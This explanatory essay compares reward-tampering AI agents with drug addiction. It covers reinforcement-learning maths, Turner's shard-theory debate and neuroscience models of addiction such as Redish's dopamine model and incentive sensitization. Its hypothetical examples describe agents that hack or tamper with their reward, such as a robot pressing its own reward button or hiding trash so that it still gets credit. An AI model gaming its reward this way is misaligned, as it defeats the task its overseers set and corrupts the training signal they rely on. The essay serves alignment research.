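# Is an AI agent that can tamper with its reward like a drug addict?

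## What are reward, dopamine and reward tampering, and how do drugs enter the argument?

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by scoring what it does. The agent acts, a program or a person gives the result a number, called the reward, and a learning rule adjusts the agent so that behaviour that scored well becomes more common. An agent with enough access could raise the number without doing the task, by manipulating the program or person that assigns it. AI safety researchers call this reward tampering, and some compare it to drug addiction. Addictive drugs act on dopamine, a chemical messenger that many neuroscientists believe carries the brain's own learning signal. So a capable agent might become like an addict once it can tamper with its reward. But the comparison would be misleading if drugs do something to a brain that training never does to an agent.

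### Training a robot to bin trash

Consider a robot that tidies a kitchen. When it drops a piece of trash into the bin, a supervisor presses a button, and the press delivers a reward of 1. Nothing else earns anything. (The set-up comes, slightly altered, from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by an AI safety researcher that shaped much of the argument about reward and addiction.)

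The robot's policy is the rule that picks its actions, usually a neural network in practice. It takes the camera images as input and outputs π(a|s), the probability of each action a in situation s. Before training, the robot's actions are close to random, so it puts its first can in the bin more or less by accident.

Many learning methods also keep a value estimate, V(s), which is a prediction of the reward that will follow from situation s. Learning then runs on the gap between prediction and outcome. If the robot goes from situation s to situation s′ and collects reward r on the way, the prediction error is

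δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The learner moves V(s) by a small fraction of δ. Suppose the fraction is 0.1, γ is 1 and every estimate starts at zero. On the first success the robot stands at the bin with a can in its gripper, lets go and gets the press. δ is 1, and the estimate for "at the bin with a can" rises to 0.1. On the second success something happens earlier in the sequence: when the robot goes from seeing a can to holding it at the bin, no reward arrives, but V(s′) is now 0.1, so δ is 0.1 and the estimate for "can in view" rises to 0.01.

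After a few hundred successes, both estimates are near 1. The press now produces almost no prediction error, because the estimates already include it. The first glimpse of a can still produces an error if it happens in a room where the robot could not have predicted trash. If the supervisor falls asleep and there is no press, δ at the bin is about −1.

Before the press the robot did plenty of things. It turned left, drove round a chair, beeped, gripped the can, let go. Working out which of these to strengthen is the problem of credit assignment. Value estimates solve part of it by passing credit back one step at a time. Policy-gradient methods, a family that includes the algorithms REINFORCE and PPO, change the policy directly. They compare how well an action turned out with a baseline, call the difference the advantage, A, and shift the network's weights θ in proportion to

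A · ∇θ log π(a|s)

The second factor is the direction of change in the weights that makes action a more likely in situation s. If the robot earns 0.4 per attempt on average and this attempt earned 1, A is 0.6, and everything the robot did during the attempt becomes somewhat more likely, including the useless beep. The beep is as likely in failed attempts as in successful ones, so its changes roughly cancel over thousands of attempts. Reward appears in this formula only as part of the multiplier A. The policy doesn't need to receive the reward as an input, and the formula doesn't require the network to represent reward at all.

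### Dopamine

The brain seems to have a signal that behaves like δ. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a short burst when an animal gets juice it did not expect. Once a light reliably comes before the juice, the burst moves to the light, and the juice produces little response. If the light comes on and no juice follows, firing dips below its resting rate at about the moment the juice was due. The robot's numbers follow the same pattern, which is why many researchers interpret dopamine as a prediction error. David Redish's model of addiction starts from that interpretation, but other neuroscientists dispute it. Some hold that dopamine makes cues attractive and gets the animal moving towards them, while a separate process teaches the animal what the cues are worth. Others propose different learning rules that would produce similar bursts. An older idea, that dopamine is the pleasure of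 a reward, has less support. *Pavlov's dogs, dopamine and drug use* (2015) describes twenty years of experiments that went against it.

The brain also needs a source of reward, and it has to produce that reward itself because no supervisor supplies it. Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, described two layers in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. The lower layer consists of simple circuits, fixed by the genome, that respond to sensory experiences such as sweetness. The upper layer is a learned value function, which turns reliable predictors of reward into reinforcers themselves. For example, a dog whose treats always follow a certain sound comes to find the sound rewarding.

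### Tampering with the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use "reward process" for everything between the world and the number: the program that computes the reward, the sensors that feed it, and any channel through which people correct it. Reward tampering, in their definition, is inappropriate influence by the agent on that process. Reward hacking is the wider term and covers high reward by any unintended route. A robot that tips out the bin at night and bins the same cans again in the morning has hacked its reward without tampering, since the supervisor's rule is still one press per can and the supervisor is still the one pressing. A robot that presses the button itself has tampered. (Tampering comes in several kinds, depending on which part of the process the agent reaches.)

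An older name for tampering is wireheading, after experiments with electrodes in the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a button that sent current into what people then took for the brain's pleasure centre, and the rats pressed it until they neglected food and sleep. Everitt and colleagues list this as a real case of tampering, along with hedonic drugs. They define a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimizes its cumulative reward, and then work out when tampering would serve such an agent. Whether training produces such an agent is a separate question, and Turner disagrees with what he takes to be the common view on it.

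### Does training make an agent want reward?

Turner and Pope presented shard theory in 2022 as an account of how people acquire their values. A shard is an influence on decisions that is learned through reinforcement and active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet or the joke. This forms a friendship-shard that pushes the person towards the friend's company whenever the friend is around. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) gives a similar example of a baby and a lollipop, using a deliberately crude rule for credit assignment that strengthens whatever computations ran in the last thirty seconds and were not running just before that. Applied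 often enough, even this rule leaves the baby with circuits that make it reach for bright red disks.

By the same logic, the trash robot should end up with a circuit like "if a can is near the centre of view, grab it". Turner argues that although reward produces these circuits, they are about cans, so the robot need not come to want reward. Credit assignment could strengthen thoughts about reward only if they were already present when the reward arrived. Turner grants that this can happen. For example, someone who eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be may gradually become a person who eats for the reward.

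(He corrected one detail in November 2022. The essay had first described reward as reinforcing whatever computations preceded it, which is not true of policy gradients in general; the revised text has reward making certain actions more likely in certain situations.)

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. It would choose the reward of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. A robot that met the definition would choose a button press with the trash still on the floor over a clean floor with no press. Because the definition concerns choices, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward. Turner adds in a footnote that most people would probably choose the pleasure over the pizza unless they were really hungry. This seems slightly at odds with his thesis, though how much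 depends on how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, which he says he doesn't know.

One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it ought to produce agents that aim at it. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that aim at fitness. Besides, if the robot gets a press exactly when trash lands in the bin, then selecting for presses is equally selecting for binned trash. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the essay that "exactly when" is an extremely strong condition. Real supervisors make mistakes, and if this one sometimes presses the button for trash that the robot has pushed under a rug, a policy that aims at the press will outscore one that aims at clean floors, and gradient descent will tend to favour it. Much of the disagreement is about how often reward and task diverge during training,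 and whether the agent understands enough by then to notice.

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting", with PPO and REINFORCE as examples. A model-free agent acts directly from its policy, while a model-based agent predicts what its options would lead to and picks among them. If a model-based agent ranks its options by predicted reward, it looks much more like a reward optimizer from the start. In the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd argues that the advanced systems worth worrying about will pursue maximum reward even more than people do, unless their builders take great care to prevent it. Another contributor to the thread doubts that the essay's thesis holds even in the model-free setting, since a model-free algorithm can train a network that has learned to do model-based planning internally.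 Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. By 2025 Turner had conceded that they could therefore have reward-focused thoughts early on, which training on human feedback may well reinforce.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes says he thinks human intelligence comes from model-based reinforcement learning within a lifetime. If he is right, the essay as now limited does not strictly cover humans, addicted or not.

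### Where the addict comes in

Turner's essay first uses drugs to argue that the convergence theorems for some textbook algorithms don't describe how people learn. These theorems prove that, under certain conditions, the agent ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of value estimates and repeatedly copies value from each situation back to the situations that lead to it. If taking cocaine gives a reward of 1,000 and is a hundred steps away, with the discount factor γ at 0.99, then after enough rounds the drug adds about 366 to the value of your current situation. If no nearer reward competes with that, the algorithm's policy is to go and take the cocaine. Turner comments that a learning algorithm with this guarantee could force you to become an addict, and that people's algorithms plainly do not. The theorems assume that the learner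 tries everything or starts with a full table of consequences. A person can decline to try cocaine, and an agent that tried every action once would soon die.

Some people do try it, however, and keep taking it even as they lose nearly everything else they care about. If people are reinforcement learners, and if the drug delivers reward or something close to it, then addicts look like reward optimizers, because they take the reward without the pizza that would normally produce it. Turner himself called the human case the strongest evidence left for agents that intrinsically value reward, because some people value it strongly, many more do so weakly, and people are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant ways. Christiano was less sure that people are reinforcement learners in those ways. Human brains seemed to him to do much besides search for a high-reward policy, so he thought what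 people want is weak evidence about what trained agents will want. He was objecting to an inference from ordinary people, who do not chase reward above all, but the same caution applies to an inference from addicts.

Commenters also disagreed about how much weight to give the example of addicts. Matthew Gray, who writes as Vaniver, said that Turner seemed reassured that heroin addiction happens only sometimes, while Gray was alarmed that it happens at all. Turner answered that if people differ so much in their susceptibility, a designer who knew what to select for could bring it close to zero with fairly little selection.

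Shard theorists have two replies to the argument from addicts. One is that drugs act directly on the brain's reinforcement machinery, bypassing the usual process by which behaviour earns reward. On this view, addiction shows what happens when something triggers the learning signal directly, but not that trained agents come to value reward.

The other reply is the foresight argument, which Udell makes using heroin as his example. People can predict that the drug would greatly strengthen one shard at the expense of everything else they value, so most avoid it. Similarly, an agent that could predict how pressing its reward button would change its values would leave the button alone to protect the values it has.

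## What does an addictive drug do to the brain's learning signal?

Shard theorists claim that drugs act directly on the brain's reinforcement machinery, and pharmacology supports part of this. Cocaine, nicotine and heroin all raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that receives signals from the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. But they raise it by different routes, and all three have other effects on the brain. It is less clear whether the extra dopamine acts as a false prediction error, since experiments on rats have had mixed results.

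### How cocaine, nicotine and opioids raise dopamine

A dopamine neuron signals to the next cell by releasing dopamine into the narrow gap between them. Transporter proteins then pump the dopamine back into the neuron, which ends the signal. Cocaine blocks these transporters, so whatever dopamine the neuron releases stays in the gap for longer. (Amphetamine, another stimulant, makes the neuron release more of its stored dopamine.)

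Nicotine acts earlier, on the neuron's firing. It activates receptors for acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, in the part of the midbrain that contains the dopamine neurons' cell bodies. The neurons then fire more bursts.

Opioids such as heroin and morphine activate the mu-opioid receptor, which normally responds to opioids the brain makes itself. In the textbook account, this raises dopamine indirectly, by suppressing cells that inhibit the dopamine neurons.

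Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), calls cocaine's effect on dopamine direct and the effects of nicotine and heroin indirect. That is right if "direct" means acting on dopamine itself. But Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, point out that cocaine doesn't make dopamine neurons fire. It tends to make them fire less, partly because the extra dopamine activates receptors on the neurons that reduce their firing. If the brain learns from bursts of firing, nicotine drives the learning signal more directly than cocaine does.

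Still, all three drugs raise dopamine whether or not the brain has detected anything worth having, and this matters for the shard theorists' argument. When an animal eats, by contrast, its dopamine response depends on circuits that detect sweetness or some other sign of the food's value.

Opioids complicate this. The textbook chapter *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) notes that activity at mu-opioid receptors signals pleasure in mammals. So heroin probably imitates the brain's signal that something good has happened, as well as the learning signal that follows from it. Some of heroin's effect also doesn't depend on dopamine. Seriès's university lecture *Examples of Reinforcement Learning Models applied to Computational Psychiatry* reproduces a review of the animal evidence, which reports that rats will press a lever to get opioids delivered directly into the nucleus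 accumbens, and that opioids still reinforce behaviour there after experimenters have destroyed all the dopamine connections to it.

Even cocaine, which blocks the dopamine transporter, also blocks the reuptake of serotonin and noradrenaline. According to the same review, mice that lack the gene for the dopamine transporter still learn to give themselves cocaine. *Cocaine reward and locomotion stimulation in mice with reduced dopamine transporter expression* describes a similar result in mice that have much less of the transporter than normal. The experimenters gave the mice cocaine in one of two chambers and later measured where they chose to spend time. The altered mice came to prefer the cocaine chamber about as much as normal mice did, at both a low and a high dose. But drugs that block dopamine receptors make cocaine less reinforcing, so dopamine does play some part. Redish acknowledged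 in 2004 that raising dopamine is not the only effect of these drugs and probably not the only reason they are addictive.

### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Once the trash robot has come to expect the supervisor's press, the press teaches it nothing more. Redish, a neuroscientist, proposed that a drug prevents this from happening. If dopamine is the prediction error, and a drug produces dopamine chemically, then the brain registers a positive error at every dose, even when the dose was exactly what it expected. He wrote the error as

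δ = max(γ(R + V′) − V + D, D)

where R is the ordinary reward that comes with the drug, V is the value estimate for the situation before the dose, V′ is the estimate for the situation after it, and D is the size of the chemical surge. (The paper raises γ to the power of the delay before the dose, and it discounts R along with V′, which the robot's formula did not do. With γ at 1 these differences disappear.) The "max" puts a floor under the error: however high V has climbed, δ cannot fall below D.

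Redish adds that the formula reduces to the ordinary one when D is 0, but this holds only while the error is positive or zero. A floor of 0 would stop an animal from learning that its usual food no longer comes, so the floor makes sense only for drugs.

Suppose R is 1, D is 0.5, γ is 1 and V′ is 0, and V moves by a tenth of the error each time. The table gives V after a number of doses, next to the estimates for two non-drug rewards.

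| Times received | Ordinary reward of 1 | Ordinary reward of 1.5 | Reward of 1 plus a drug surge of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |

For the first eleven doses, the drug has the same effect as an ordinary reward of 1.5. At the eleventh dose V passes 1, and from then on the floor applies. The error stays at 0.5, and every further dose adds 0.05 to V, with no limit. An ordinary reward of 1.5 stops changing V once the learner expects it, so in this model a drug is not just a very large reward. If the supervisor gave the robot a reward of 1.5 for each can instead of 1, the robot's estimates would rise by half and stay there.

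In his simulations Redish used a much smaller surge, 0.025 against an ordinary reward of 1. He wanted the ordinary reward to explain why people start using a drug, and the slow accumulation of surges to explain why some later use it compulsively. The simulated agents chose between two actions, one leading to the drug and the other to an alternative reward. The more often an agent had taken the drug, the larger the alternative had to be to draw it away. This suggests that paying people to stay off a drug should work best early on. Redish also attached a cost to each choice. As costs rose, the agents' choice of natural rewards fell about twice as steeply as their choice of the drug. This fits economists' finding that real drug users buy less when the price goes up, but not much less.

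Redish thought the brain would compensate for repeated doses, keeping the value of a drug from growing without limit. He tried a version of the model in which each dose weakened the effect of dopamine by one per cent, leaving about 37 per cent of its original strength after a hundred doses. Values then stayed finite, and the agents behaved much as before.

Some early evidence fit Redish's model. With food, the dopamine burst moves to the cue, but in the model a drug should produce two bursts, one at the cue and another at the drug. Phillips and colleagues had already recorded both in rats that had learned to associate a light and sound with cocaine. Aragona and colleagues later found both responses too, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, the response to the cue in its core and the response to the drug in the surrounding shell. The model has only one signal, so it doesn't explain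 why the responses occur in different places.

### Can cocaine disappoint a rat?

A sharper test uses an effect called blocking. A rat hears a tone before each delivery of food until it learns that the tone predicts food. Then the experimenter adds a light, so that the tone and light come on together before the food. When the light later comes on alone, the rat behaves as if the light predicted nothing. The usual explanation is that the tone already predicted the food completely, so there was no prediction error from which to learn about the light.

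Redish's model implies that blocking should not occur with an addictive drug. If a light is added to a tone that already predicts the drug, the light should still gain value, because the drug always produces a prediction error of at least D. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007, but their rats showed blocking.

Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, tested a different consequence of the floor. Their rats learned to press two levers that gave the same dose of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Suppose V for the remaining lever has reached 2, and the smaller dose has an R of 0.5 and a D of 0.25. An ordinary learner would get a large negative error and value the lever less. In Redish's formula the error is 0.25, so the lever gains value even though the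 dose is worse than expected. The rats seem to have registered a negative error, which the formula rules out, and Redish accepts that the results did not fit his model.

Jaffe and colleagues thought nicotine would be a fairer test than cocaine because nicotine makes dopamine neurons fire in bursts. They assigned each of 134 rats to receive either food or nicotine as a reward. For ten days, some rats received the reward together with a cue (a light or a pulsing tone), while others received the cue and the reward at separate times. Then, for four days, every rat received the reward with a new cue. If blocking occurred, rats whose old cue had reliably come with the reward would learn less about the new one. To measure this learning, the experimenters gave the rats two levers, one that briefly switched on the new cue and one that did nothing. A rat that had learned nothing about the new cue should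 press both levers about equally.

The food rats showed blocking. Those without a reliable old cue made 69 per cent of their presses on the lever for the new cue, and those with one made 59 per cent. Among the nicotine rats the figures were 55 and 57 per cent, so the old cue made no detectable difference. But this is weak evidence that nicotine abolishes blocking, because neither nicotine group pressed for the new cue reliably more than chance, so there may have been no learning for the old cue to block.

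So the case for Redish's model rested on seven rats. Of the nicotine rats with a reliable old cue, these were the quarter that pressed most for that cue. They made 91 per cent of their presses for the old cue and 74 per cent for the new one, a drop too small to be statistically significant in so few animals. Eight food rats chosen in the same way dropped from 92 to 66 per cent, which was significant. The contrast is suggestive, but the drop in the nicotine rats could still be real. The rats had also had ten days with the old cue and only four with the new one, and Jaffe and colleagues recommend more training with the new cue.

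Redish describes the experiment more favourably in his 2021 chapter. He writes that most rats showed normal blocking with nicotine and that the high responders did not, as his model predicts. The paper doesn't quite show this, since the nicotine rats as a group had hardly learned about the new cue. He also suggests, more broadly, that the model describes the minority of animals that lose control of their drug use, while the rest just keep the drug in their body at a preferred level. That could be true, and it would explain why the experiments on whole groups of rats went against his model. But as of his chapter, no one had checked whether the rats that fail to show blocking also behave like addicts in other ways, such as crossing an electrified floor to reach cocaine.

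*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), by Dezfouli and colleagues, keeps the drug surge but changes the formula to measure rewards against a baseline that rises with long-term use. The model predicts blocking with cocaine, in line with Panlilio's result, and its simulated agents still seek the drug despite punishment.

There is better evidence for the idea behind the formula, that artificial dopamine at the right moment can cause learning, than for the formula itself. Steinberg and colleagues in 2013 and Chang and colleagues in 2016 used optogenetics, a technique that switches chosen neurons on or off with light. By stimulating or silencing midbrain dopamine neurons as a reward arrived, they changed what animals learned in blocking experiments. Light can produce a dopamine burst lasting about a second, which a dose of cocaine cannot do. This may be part of why cocaine's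 effects are less neat than the model predicts, but it also means that we can learn less about cocaine from the optogenetic results.

Some evidence also suggests that the size of the drug's surge depends on what the animal expects. *Certain or uncertain cocaine expectations influences accumbens dopamine responses to self-administered cocaine* compared rats whose cues reliably signalled cocaine with rats whose cues were uninformative, and found that expectation affected the dopamine response to the drug. This is compatible with Redish's formula, in which expectation also matters until V has passed R. But if expectation kept altering the response in long-trained animals, D would not be the fixed quantity the model needs.

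### How much do rats value cocaine?

If each dose raises the value of a drug, experienced animals should value it very highly. Researchers can test this by requiring more lever presses for each dose than for the one before and seeing when the animal gives up. Rats keep pressing longer for cocaine than for saccharin-sweetened water. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory gave the same kind of rats a choice between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever, most chose saccharin.

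Redish thinks the two tests engage different decision systems in the brain, which value cocaine differently. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers a simpler explanation. Cocaine is a stimulant, and a rat with several doses in its body may press more because it is more active. The experimenters therefore repeated the test in which the number of presses required for a reward rises. They used 23 new rats and added a ten-minute wait after each reward, long enough for the stimulant effect of a dose to wear off. The wait reduced the number of presses that rats would make for cocaine to about the number they would make for sweet water, but it didn't change the number for sweet water.

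So a high rate of drug-taking is not good evidence of a high value estimate, at least for stimulants. A minority of rats choose cocaine when a sweet alternative is available, and Perry and colleagues found that these rats also overvalue cocaine in other tests. The runaway value in Redish's model may describe this minority, but it does not describe most rats that have learned to take cocaine.

### Drugs that make cues more attractive

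The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have a different theory of what the extra dopamine does. They propose that dopamine makes an animal want things, and that wanting something is separate from liking it. Part of the evidence comes from the recognisable facial expressions rats make when they taste something pleasant or disgusting. Changing rats' dopamine alters how hard they work for a reward but not these expressions, while changing their opioid signals does alter the expressions. Similarly, in early experiments with electrodes in human brains, the stimulation that patients repeated most was not always the one they described as most pleasant.

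According to Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes this wanting system more sensitive. Cues such as a pipe, or the street where someone used to buy drugs, then trigger increasingly strong wanting, even if the drug gives the same pleasure as before or less. How strongly a cue triggers wanting depends on what the animal has learned about the cue and on the current state of its brain, which a drug can change without any new learning.

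Redish replied in 2004 that his model could already account for wanting. He said that incentive salience, Robinson and Berridge's term for this wanting, corresponds to the high value of a situation the animal can reach by acting, and that the animal needs dopamine to learn that value. The two accounts make different predictions when an animal learns about a cue first and receives the drug only afterwards. If dopamine only drives learning, drug doses unrelated to the cue should not change how strongly the cue attracts the animal, whereas if drugs sensitize wanting, the attraction should grow.

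*Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports such an experiment. Rats learned to press a lever for food and, separately, that a cue signalled food. Some then received repeated cocaine injections, followed by a period without the drug, while a control group received no cocaine. Afterwards, the cue made the cocaine-treated rats press the lever more, but the control rats hardly responded to it. A cue that did not signal food had no such effect on either group. The experiment used only 24 rats, and the difference between the groups was of borderline statistical significance. However, this result is hard to explain as learning about cocaine, since neither the cue nor the lever had ever led to cocaine.

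Nicotine is a weak reinforcer by itself, but it makes animals work harder for other rewards. Palmatier, Kellicut and colleagues (2014) found in *The incentive amplifying effects of nicotine are reduced* that drugs that block dopamine receptors weaken this effect in rats. Nicotine's effect on other rewards is hard to explain if a drug only adds a surge to its own value.

The pattern of drug use also affects motivation. Rats with intermittent access to limited amounts of cocaine can later work harder for it than rats with continuous access, even though they have taken much less. This suggests that the drug's value doesn't rise by a fixed amount with every dose, because if it did, the rats that took less should have been less motivated.

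Incentive sensitization is compatible with the prediction-error interpretation of dopamine, but it requires that dopamine do more than drive learning. Differences between individual rats also suggest that it does. When a lever slides into the cage shortly before food arrives elsewhere, some rats approach and gnaw the lever, while others go straight to where the food will appear. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food, but only the rats that approach the lever seem to want it, in that they will work just to make it appear.

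The simple formula for δ also leaves some findings about dopamine unexplained. Gershman (2017) discusses how dopamine responses grow or shrink with the range of rewards on offer, so that the same surprise can produce a different response in a different setting. His solution keeps the prediction error but has the brain track how uncertain it is about coming rewards, instead of storing a single estimate. Redish noted in his original paper that the dip in firing when an expected reward fails to arrive is far smaller than the burst for an unexpected one, which the formula doesn't account for. He added that the simple model describes badly what happens when rewards stop, because its values fade away, whereas in real animals behaviour that has disappeared can come back quickly. That is a serious gap in a model of addiction, since relapse after a long period off the drug is one of the main things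 to explain.

### Habits

A third account says that drugs turn drug-taking into a habit, in the narrow sense psychologists give the word. An animal acts by planning if it presses a lever because it expects cheese and wants cheese. It acts by habit if the sight of the lever is enough to make it press. Experimenters tell the two apart by making the animal sick after it eats cheese, so that it no longer wants any, and then putting it back in front of the lever. An animal that was planning stops pressing, while one acting by habit continues, at least for a while.

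Rats normally pass this test after a little training and fail it after a lot. Several experiments suggest that cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol speed up this change, and Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins have argued that addiction involves a similar shift. The cocaine-injected rats that responded so strongly to the food cue also showed more habitual behaviour in a later part of the same study. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* presents a human version of the test, with 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 with no history of drug or alcohol abuse. The participants learned which actions earned points towards money and which avoided an electric shock, and the experimenters then reduced the value of some outcomes. The cocaine-dependent group tended to keep responding for outcomes that had lost their value. Since the rewards had nothing to do with drugs, this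 looks like a general tendency towards habit. But we can't tell from this comparison whether cocaine caused the tendency or whether people who form habits easily are more likely to become addicted.

Habit alone can't explain addiction either. Redish gives the example of someone who robs a shop to buy drugs. Most people haven't robbed shops often enough for it to become a habit, and the robbery only makes sense as a means of getting the drug. Craving also seems to require some expectation of the thing craved.

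Theories of addiction make different predictions about a rat that has pressed a lever for cocaine for several weeks. If the experimenter halves the dose, only Redish's original model predicts that the lever will keep gaining value. If the experimenter plays a sound that the rat associated with food before it ever had cocaine, only incentive sensitization predicts that the sound will now excite the rat more than it used to. If the experimenter makes cocaine itself unpleasant, only the habit account gives a specific reason for the rat to keep pressing. But the habit account doesn't explain why a rat would invent a new way to get the drug after the lever is removed.

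More than one of these accounts could be true. Redish and colleagues surveyed theories of addiction in 2008 and concluded that each describes a different way the brain's decision systems can fail. A drug might inflate a value estimate in one person and speed up habit formation in another, while a third might plan well but have false beliefs about what the drug will do. On this view, addiction is a symptom with several possible causes, and treatment should depend on the cause.

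## Does an addict want reward, or the drug?

If addicts value reward itself, then at least one kind of learning system can come to value reward, and a trained agent might too. If they instead value cocaine or heroin, addiction shows only that a strong enough learning signal makes a brain want whatever came before it. We could test this by asking what an addict would accept instead of the drug. Most of the evidence suggests that addicts want a particular drug, or a particular thing it does for them, and would not accept reward from another source. But many people knowingly take drugs for the feeling, and their behavior is harder to explain without saying that they value something like reward.

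### How a drug could create a desire for itself

Turner doesn't set out the direct-stimulation reply for drugs in *Reward is not the optimization target*, but we can reconstruct it from his account of eating pizza. In that account, the taste triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "The pizza shop is nearby". Suppose someone smokes cocaine for the first time at a friend's flat. Their dopamine rises although their brain has detected nothing worth having. Credit assignment works the same way regardless of where the dopamine came from, so it strengthens whatever led up to it: saying yes to this friend, picking up the pipe, inhaling. After enough repetitions, the sight of the pipe triggers these responses. The person has now formed a cocaine-shard without needing to think about reward.

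The policy-gradient formula gives the same result. Suppose a drug adds 0.5 to the advantage of whatever the agent has just done. An action that turned out slightly worse than usual, with an advantage of −0.2, now has an advantage of 0.3, so the update makes it more likely instead of less. The drug has changed only the advantage. If a fault in the trash robot added 0.5 to the advantage every time it beeped, the robot would learn to beep, and it would have no more interest in reward than before. (Nobody has shown that the brain learns by policy gradients, so this is only an analogy.)

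In *peligrietzer's shortform*, the forum contributor peligrietzer applies shard theory to a drug more explicitly, using the example of taking ketamine before studying maths. The drug directly reinforced the thought of doing this again. But peligrietzer ended up disinclined to repeat it, because the experience also showed that it had consequences that an existing, more powerful shard opposed. On this account, direct reinforcement is one of many influences on a person, and it doesn't always determine what they do.

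The experience of certain hospital patients gives the reply some support. In *Craving for drugs*, the philosopher Hanna Pickard (2024) describes people who take opioids for pain and become physically dependent without realising it. After they go home, they get fever, aches and nausea, and think they have flu. They don't crave opioids, because they have never learned that an opioid would stop the symptoms. So the drug's action on the brain was not enough to create a craving. As the reply would predict, the craving had to form around the experience of taking the drug and getting relief. However, Pickard adds that if someone told these patients what was wrong, they would typically want an opioid, so people can also come to want a drug by reasoning.

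The reply shows that addiction could arise in someone who doesn't value reward, but not that real addicts are like this. If the person at the friend's flat thinks "this is going to feel amazing" while holding the pipe, credit assignment will strengthen that thought too.

### Would another source do?

Turner's definition of a reward optimizer suggests a test. Someone who valued reward itself would give up heroin for anything that delivered the same reward more easily, while someone who valued heroin would still want heroin. The test is hard to apply because nothing in the brain corresponds exactly to the number that the trash robot receives. "Reward" could mean the response of the innate circuits that detect things like sweetness, the burst of dopamine, or the pleasure of the experience, and an addict might want one of these without wanting the others.

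Some addicts clearly want something other than pleasure. Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, describe the same split between wanting and liking in humans as in rats. People with low dopamine, because of Parkinson's disease or because researchers have suppressed it, rate sugar just as pleasant as other people do, and raising people's dopamine does not raise their ratings. In addiction, they say, a person can want a drug without liking it at all. Some addicts relapse long after withdrawal is over, expecting no pleasure from the drug and seeing nothing good in it, so pleasure from another source would not give them what they want.

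Alternatively, these addicts may misjudge what the drug is worth. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that minds aim at a quantity he calls basic value, which they cannot observe directly. Reward signals are evidence about basic value, as light on the retina is evidence about distance. Manufactured reward is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and if it misleads systematically, learning may never arrive at the right value. He thinks people can discount such evidence once they know its source. But the addicts Holton and Berridge describe know the drug is bad for them in every way and still want it.

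Cocaine and heroin both raise dopamine, so an addict who wanted only dopamine should be willing to swap one for the other. But in a study by David Epstein and colleagues, which Pickard cites, people addicted to several drugs tended to crave and use cocaine when they were in a good mood or had good news, and heroin when they were sad or angry. Even rats tend to prefer heroin in their home cage and cocaine elsewhere. A desire for dopamine from any source doesn't explain these preferences. A set of shards that different situations activate fits them better.

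Pickard also reports that people addicted to cocaine rate food and sex above drugs when researchers ask how pleasant or desirable each is in general. The order reverses when they imagine that they are already under the influence.

An addict's preference for one drug over another doesn't prove that they want the drug itself rather than the reward. An investor who cares only about money may insist on one particular share because it pays best, and heroin may give a sad person more reward than cocaine does. Ruling this out would require keeping the reward the same and changing something else. A study of smokers comes close. After smoking a cigarette that contained nicotine, they reported a satisfied craving only if they believed that it contained nicotine. The same chemical had reached the brain either way, so they seem to have wanted to smoke a real cigarette, not just to get nicotine. But the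 reward may have differed too, because expectations can change how much dopamine a drug releases, as experiments on rats and cocaine suggest.

Experiments in which rats turn down drugs raise a similar difficulty. In Serge Ahmed's laboratory, about 90 per cent of rats chose saccharin over cocaine, according to Pickard, even at high doses of cocaine and when the sweet water required many more lever presses. Marco Venniro and colleagues offered rats a choice between a drug and the company of another rat. Nearly all of them chose company, whatever the drug and the dose, unless the experimenters delayed it or punished the choice with electric shocks. These rats were not compelled to choose the largest dopamine surge available. Their choices count against the idea that a drug is an overwhelmingly large reward. But they don't show what the rats value, because a rat that valued reward itself would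 also choose company if it found company more rewarding.

They also change how we should read the early experiments in which 90 per cent of rats given unlimited cocaine kept pressing the lever and died within three weeks. Those rats lived alone in bare cages with nothing of interest except the lever. Pickard thinks they kept pressing more because they had nothing better to do than because the drug was so powerful.

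### Do addicts choose the drug?

Some neuroscientists think addiction is a habit. If they are right, it may be wrong to say that an addict wants anything. This would help the shard theorists' case, because an addict who acts without a goal is hardly evidence that learners make reward their goal.

The psychologist Lee Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, argues that most human addiction is not like this. Some of his evidence comes from a version of the lever-and-cheese test in which smokers choose between earning points towards tobacco or food. After they smoke their fill or see health warnings, they immediately choose tobacco less often, so they must be taking into account what it is now worth to them.

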